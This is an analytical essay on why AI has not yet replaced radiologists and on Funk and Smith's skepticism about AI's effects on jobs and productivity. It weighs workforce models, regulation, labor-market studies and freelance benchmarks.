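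So far, AI has not come close to halving reading time. At Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, median reporting time for chest CT scans fell by 14.6%, from 21.3 minutes to 18.2, after the hospital introduced a program that assesses lung nodules, according to AuntMinnie's sponsored article *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*. Even for a radiologist who spends 80% of working time reading scans, that would save only about 12% of labor, and growth in scanning would offset that in less than three years. The study compared the year before the program was introduced with the year after, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

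Software that points out abnormalities can also add work. Curtis Langlotz, the Stanford radiologist, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that it can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which of its findings are real. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared such programs to a backseat driver and told Wachter he would rather they took over the driving.

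British data are a partial check on whether American payment rules are to blame. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports that 75% of departments in the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census used AI, but even report drafting, the most labor-saving use, reduced workload in only 24% of departments. The article attributes this partly to a lack of staff and expertise to introduce AI properly. The results give some support to Funk and Smith, who blamed the tools, but even an accurate program can fail to save time.

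### Langlotz's estimate

The most detailed projection is in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025), which divides radiologists' work into tasks, estimates how various uses of AI would change the time each task takes, and combines the effects. It projects that, for a fixed number of scans, AI will cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%.

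Most of the saving comes from two uses that are not yet routine. Langlotz assumes that software that drafts reports will cut interpretation time by 20%, and that other software will handle half of mammograms and 40% of plain X-rays with no radiologist involved. Programs that detect abnormalities or move urgent scans up the queue, which dominated the early market, save almost nothing. Interpreting scans and performing procedures together take two-thirds of working time in the model, and raising that share to 80% increases the saving only to 35%. The result is less sensitive to this share than the illustration above because Langlotz also assumes that AI will save time on other tasks.

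Langlotz concludes that job losses are unlikely because growth in scanning will probably more than offset the hours saved. The paper doesn't model that growth. Offsetting a 33% cut in hours takes 49% more scans, but five years of growth at 4.6% a year adds only 25%, so radiologists would work about 16% fewer hours in total. Langlotz notes that the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in a decade, but even if all scanning grew that fast, hours would still fall by about 5%.

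The conclusion is easier to defend if adoption is slow. Langlotz calls the projected saving the likely upper end, since few hospitals will adopt every tool. At recent growth rates, hours would hold steady if AI saved 20% instead of 33%. A shortage also lets hospitals absorb a saving by leaving vacancies unfilled and easing workloads before they cut jobs. Still, many of the inputs are Langlotz's own judgments because nobody has measured them, and the model is less reassuring about the 2030s than its headline suggests.

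### Clearance, payment and liability

Whether AI can take over a radiologist's work depends on regulation as well as software. The FDA treats programs that assist a physician differently from autonomous ones, which issue findings that no physician checks. According to Mousa, the maker of an autonomous program must show that it will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is beyond the program's abilities. Companies also tend to need a separate clearance for each diagnosis, which takes many months and can cost more than $1 million, according to Wachter. But a CT scan of a patient with unexplained weight loss could reveal any of hundreds of conditions.

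Payment rules also make it harder to replace radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in 2026 that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programs, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with software would save their salaries but lose those payments.

Malpractice insurers are also wary, fearing that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Mousa found that their contracts now often exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". IDx-DR is a program that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a physician. Its maker deals with these exclusions by agreeing to cover the clinic's losses if the software errs under approved conditions. The program checks only the eye for one disease, so its maker can estimate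 the risk far more easily than the maker of a general CT reader could.

These rules are partly a response to weak performance, and better evidence could loosen them. But they would keep radiologists employed for some time even if the software were excellent.

In 2022 European regulators approved a program from Oxipit that reports on normal-looking chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to Medical Xpress (2024). But American radiology groups had told the FDA that it was premature even to consider such systems. Oxipit was preparing a US application in May 2024, and Medical Xpress described this kind of automated screening as probably years away there. Even where the law allows it, automating these reports saves a smaller share of radiologists' time than of their scans, because normal X-rays are among the quickest to read.

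### Whether AI could replace radiologists now

The growing number of radiologists therefore can't show that AI reads scans badly. Employers might have kept hiring radiologists over the past decade even if the software had been superb, because scans multiplied and public insurers would not pay without a physician's final read. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* makes the legal part of this argument, that people have reasonable job security when the law forbids customers to hire anyone else. But the growth does count against the forecast, implied by Hinton's advice, that radiologists' jobs would vanish.

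Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, thinks regulation is now the main barrier. He said at a panel in March 2026 that hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that "confidently uninformed hospital administrators are a danger to patients" and that Katz had shown "zero understanding of radiology". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that AI does not yet perform consistently across hospitals, judge ambiguous cases well or bear responsibility for its errors.

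Katz and the radiologists both have money at stake, since his hospitals pay radiologists' salaries. Katz has some support for the simplest scans. Studies that Langlotz cites found that software could identify up to half of screening mammograms and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays as almost certainly normal, with no loss of overall accuracy when radiologists read the rest. In the Swedish trial, though, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. For CT, MRI and other scans, Langlotz assumes that software could take over only about 3%, and he calls even that speculative. CT alone takes up a large part of radiologists' reading time, so changing the rules now would let hospitals replace some of radiologists' reading, but far less than Katz suggested.

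## From radiology to other jobs and the economy

Funk and Smith treat Hinton's forecast about radiologists as typical of predictions about AI. Mind Matters' *AI is booming in every way except in productivity* reports that they quoted it in a MarketWatch article of May 14, 2025, to illustrate their complaint that AI's dominance "always seems to be five to 10 years away", and then discussed the industry's weak revenue and productivity. To extend their skepticism from radiology to the whole economy, they rely on older arguments about what jobs involve, how organizations work and what can be inferred from profits.

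### Tasks, jobs and processes

In Fast Company in July 2021, Funk and Smith argued that people who predict mass unemployment see the tasks a machine can do and overlook the rest of the job. They wrote that anyone who trusts a robot to cut hair because it can work scissors may be in for a surprise. They also noted that one research group had rated surgeons as more likely than meat slaughterers to lose their jobs to AI. Mind Matters' *Robots Will NOT Steal Our Jobs, Business Analysts Show* (2021) presented that ranking as hard to believe.

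The argument works well for surgeons and hairdressers, who need skilled hands. But a job can disappear even if it includes tasks that are hard to automate. Suppose AI takes over 70% of the work in an office of ten people, and the amount of work stays the same. Three people can do what is left, even if all ten jobs included something no machine could do.

Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. This is one insider's judgment, and many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it. Furman treats what the council should do in future as a separate and more important question.

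In *Productivity Increase Will Take Time in the Age of AI*, published in Mind Matters in November 2023, Funk argued that an organization may not benefit even when AI speeds up a task. He urged economists to study processes, the chains of tasks that run across an organization. He argued that writing reports faster is useful only if somebody reads them and finds more good ideas in them than before, and that a company gains more from code that fits together than from code written faster.

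Funk applied this standard to two experiments. In one, AI assistance helped customer service workers in the Philippines resolve 14% more problems per hour. He liked the measure because customers decided whether a problem was solved, but he doubted that American knowledge workers would benefit similarly, since most of the gains went to less experienced staff. The other tested the use of AI by consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Funk objected that faster consultants matter only if their clients become more productive, and pointed out that US productivity growth had slowed over fifty years in which consulting grew rapidly. That comparison proves little, because so much else changed over those decades, and Funk himself doubts that consultants caused the slowdown.

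Some people who are less skeptical of AI make arguments that support his broader point. Tom Davenport, in *Ten Reasons Why We Won't See Productivity Improvements from GenAI*, argues that companies will get substantial value only by redesigning whole processes around AI, which is hard. The economist Charles Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he also expects weak links to hold back growth. The part of a process that is hardest to replace limits the whole process, as the blog Conversable Economist explained in August 2026. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by only 19%.

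A standard formula shows how the gain can be so small. If AI provides an unlimited free supply of a share *s* of all inputs, and the other inputs stay fixed, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can use more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. It is below 1 when weak links matter. If *s* is one half, a σ of 0.2 gives 2^0.25, or about 1.19, a rise of 19%, while a σ of 0.5 doubles output. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a number that is hard to know in advance. Even 19% would be a large gain by historical standards, since over twenty years it would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to the usual growth of 2%.

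### Profits as a test of usefulness

Funk and Smith also argue that if AI were reliably useful, it would already show in company profits. They made this case in *Why LLMs Are Not Boosting Productivity* (Mind Matters, March 2025), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were slow to affect growth partly because people were reluctant to use them. Funk and Smith answered that in a free market, businesses copy any technology whose benefits exceed its costs, as farmers did with hybrid corn. Since businesses were not making much money from LLMs, they reasoned, the payoffs must still be too small. They concluded that AI was "dragging down economic growth" by diverting talent and resources from better uses.

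They cited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as evidence that LLMs were unreliable, because it gave false answers 37% of the time on SimpleQA, a factual test. They took this to mean that more than a third of everything it said was false. But SimpleQA's designers chose questions that were difficult for earlier models, so the test overstates the error rate in everyday use. Hybrid corn is also an awkward example for them, because it was very useful and still spread only gradually from region to region.

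Funk had been judging AI by its profits since at least December 2019, when he published *AI and Economic Productivity* (Funk, 2019) in IEEE Spectrum. The article began with DeepMind's 2016 announcement that AI had cut the cooling bill at a Google data center by 40%. Three years later, Funk could find no evidence of important gains at other data centers, and DeepMind's talks with Britain's National Grid had broken down. Yet McKinsey had extrapolated from such claims to forecast a 10% improvement in energy efficiency, and the consultancy PwC expected AI to add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

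Funk then examined 40 American AI start-ups, each with a valuation above $1 billion or more than $70 million in equity funding. Seventeen made basic computing hardware or software. Seven worked on cybersecurity, which he regarded as a rising cost of doing business online. Eight sold software to automate tasks, the use he found most promising, but three of those served sales and marketing, where one company mostly gains at another's expense. Only three worked in health care. None worked on housing, the largest category of American consumer spending.

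He wanted to check the start-ups' profits too, but nearly all were private companies that published no accounts, so he used figures for technology companies in general. Of those that went public in 1980, 76% were profitable, compared with 17% in 2018. This is weak evidence about AI, since the decline may mean that investors had become more patient. Profits are also a poor guide to usefulness, because a start-up can lose money even when its customers benefit. Funk's own analysis implies that marketing software can be profitable while adding little to the economy.

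OpenAI was one of the 40. Funk inferred from its vague mission that it would need many years to develop useful products, but it released ChatGPT less than three years later. In his main forecast, which was more cautious, he found it hard to feel confident that any of the 40 would give the US economy a big boost in the decade ending in December 2029.

The usual reply is that new technologies take time to pay off. Funk answers, in an article summary on his Mind Matters author page, that "short-term trends should be consistent with a long-term forecast". But his own forecast combines weak results now with large gains later. In 2019 he expected gradual improvements of the kind that had made spreadsheets and design software valuable over several decades. In November 2023 he wrote that he was "optimistic about AI in the long run". He disagrees with many enthusiasts mainly about how long the gains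 will take and whether today's investors will profit from them.

### Why Funk calls the boom a bubble

Funk thinks the gains from AI are too distant to justify what investors are spending. In *AI*, an El Podcast interview from after GPT-5's release in August 2025, he called the AI boom the biggest bubble in history. He argued that OpenAI sells its services below cost, which inflates demand for Nvidia's chips and cloud computing, and that spending on data centers would fall sharply if customers had to pay the full price. During the dot-com boom, by contrast, consumers were already spending heavily on computers, internet access and online shopping.

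Funk says there is a bubble whenever people put more money into companies than they get out. By that definition, Amazon was a bubble for the seven years it took to become profitable. Investors can also overpay for a technology that later changes how people work, as many did with the internet, so a crash would not show that AI can't replace workers. In the same interview, Funk argued separately that reports of mass unemployment caused by AI were mostly hype, and that many supposed AI layoffs were companies reversing their excessive hiring during the pandemic.

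### Occupations that forecasters thought were at risk

Employment data from before ChatGPT support Funk and Smith. In July 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a study by the sociologist Michael Handel, who examined the occupations that writers on automation cited most often. He compared their growth since 1999 with official projections to 2029 and found little sign that job losses were speeding up or that the new AI had broken earlier trends. According to DeepLearning.AI's *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs*, he identified 11 such occupations, and employment rose in many of those that automation seemed to threaten.

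Handel explained why forecasts can exaggerate job losses. Automation can lower prices and so increase demand, and employers can give workers new tasks. Some forecasters also count the wrong jobs. Estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks sometimes include all three million people in a broad category of drivers. Only 1.7 million of them drive heavy trucks, and some of those drive cement mixers, which rarely travel long distances. But Handel warned that demand protects workers only while it keeps growing. Once online shopping stops growing, for example, further automation could reduce the number of warehouse workers.

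The study is good evidence against the forecasts of the 2010s but weak evidence about LLMs, which were not in wide use when Handel wrote it. Its projections to 2029 are also only forecasts. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk, had argued that official projections lag behind technology. Frey does not expect a rapid economic boom either. In a November 2026 interview, *Carl Benedikt Frey* (Partridge, 2026), he warned people not to expect miracles from AI, because new technology does not necessarily raise productivity.

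### Productivity since 2022

US labor productivity, or economic output per hour worked, grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Four years at the higher rate would leave output per hour about 4.4% above the old trend.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused the faster growth. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University saw the start of an AI productivity boom. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) later came closer to Slok's view, concluding that AI's effects on productivity and jobs have been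 small so far and that the faster growth probably has older causes. The timing supports them, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022 and most firms still used AI lightly or not at all in 2026.

These findings support Funk's claim that big gains were not imminent, but not the stronger claim he made with Smith that AI was reducing growth. AI investment does compete with other uses of resources. Carollo and colleagues find, for instance, that it has driven up the price of memory chips. But Funk and Smith did not estimate the resulting loss, and productivity has grown faster during the AI boom than before.

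### Young workers

Some of the strongest evidence that AI may already be reducing employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied ADP's monthly records up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for hiring changes that affected a whole company. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mainly does the work instead of helping people do it, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology companies.

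The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026. 冷眸 (2026) reports in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, on the Chinese news site Huxiu, that the gap on a simpler measure grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19%, mostly because companies hired fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors still found no widespread job losses, and they warned that AI may not have caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they control for education, part of it began before generative AI became common, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

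Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and his coauthors doubt that AI explains the early decline. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) reports that Frank's team found hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI weakened in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Nearly half of the 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his coauthors think rising interest rates and cuts at large technology companies are more likely causes, since employers could hardly have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs so quickly. Their objection is convincing for 2022 and early 2023, but AI could explain more of the later decline.

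Official survey data are more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed in the survey, but still adds to the shortfall in programming employment.

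AI might also lower pay without eliminating jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations with the most AI use, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The decline was largest among the lowest earners, and top earners saw no significant effect. The end of the pandemic labor shortage may explain part of this result, because low-paid workers had received unusually large raises during the shortage.

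### Freelance projects

Employment data are a poor measure of what the newest AI systems can do, because employers take time to adopt them. For a more direct test, the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

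The first score fitted Funk and Smith's description of LLMs as useful only for narrow tasks, but the latest does not, since a freelance project combines many tasks. Most salaried jobs, however, lack the clear instructions and single finished product of a freelance project. AI also still falls short on 59% of the projects, so a client needs somebody who can recognize bad work. But the client can try AI first and hire a freelancer only if the result is poor. If checking the result takes little effort, freelancers could lose much of this work long before AI can do all of it.

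### How other jobs differ from radiology

Radiologists kept their jobs for reasons that many other workers can't count on. The table compares radiologists with translators, customer support agents and programmers.

| | Radiology | Translation | Customer support | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **License** | Required | Rare outside courts and official documents | None | None |
| **Cost of a mistake** | Possible injury and a lawsuit | High for contracts and medical texts, low for most others | Usually small and easy to correct | Varies widely, but testing catches many mistakes |
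| **Effect of lower costs on demand** | More scans, each needing a physician's final read | More translation, much of it with no translator | Limited by how many problems customers have | Potentially much more software |
| **Physical and social work** | Procedures, advice to other doctors | Interpreting in person | Calming angry customers | Finding out what users need |

Extra scans mean extra work for radiologists because of the payment rules. Cheaper translation also leads people to translate more, but they can read the extra text straight from the software, so translators may lose work even as the amount of translation grows.

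Customer support has less room for growth than radiology. Workers who resolve 14% more problems per hour, as in the Philippine experiment, need about 12% less time for the same number of problems. In radiology, growth in scanning would soon absorb a saving of that size, but a company whose customers have no more problems than last year could employ fewer agents. It might still find that software handles customers badly. Mind Matters cites the payments company Klarna as an employer that tried to replace people with AI and then began hiring again.

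Programmers are the hardest case to judge. Cheaper code could greatly increase the demand for software, but no law requires a programmer to approve it. In their MarketWatch article, Funk and Smith cited Microsoft researchers who found that programmers spend most of their time debugging, which LLMs did poorly. But LLMs were already getting better at this. The share of problems that AI could solve on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Radiology is therefore a poor guide to all three occupations, though it may be a better guide to other licensed professions, such as surgery.

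Other skeptics of rapid economic change no longer assume that AI will remain unreliable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will determine how fast it has effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, Funk could be right that the economy will change slowly even if he is wrong about how well AI will work. The argument is more convincing for hospitals, which would need new rules on payment and liability, than for freelance work, where a client can switch to AI immediately.
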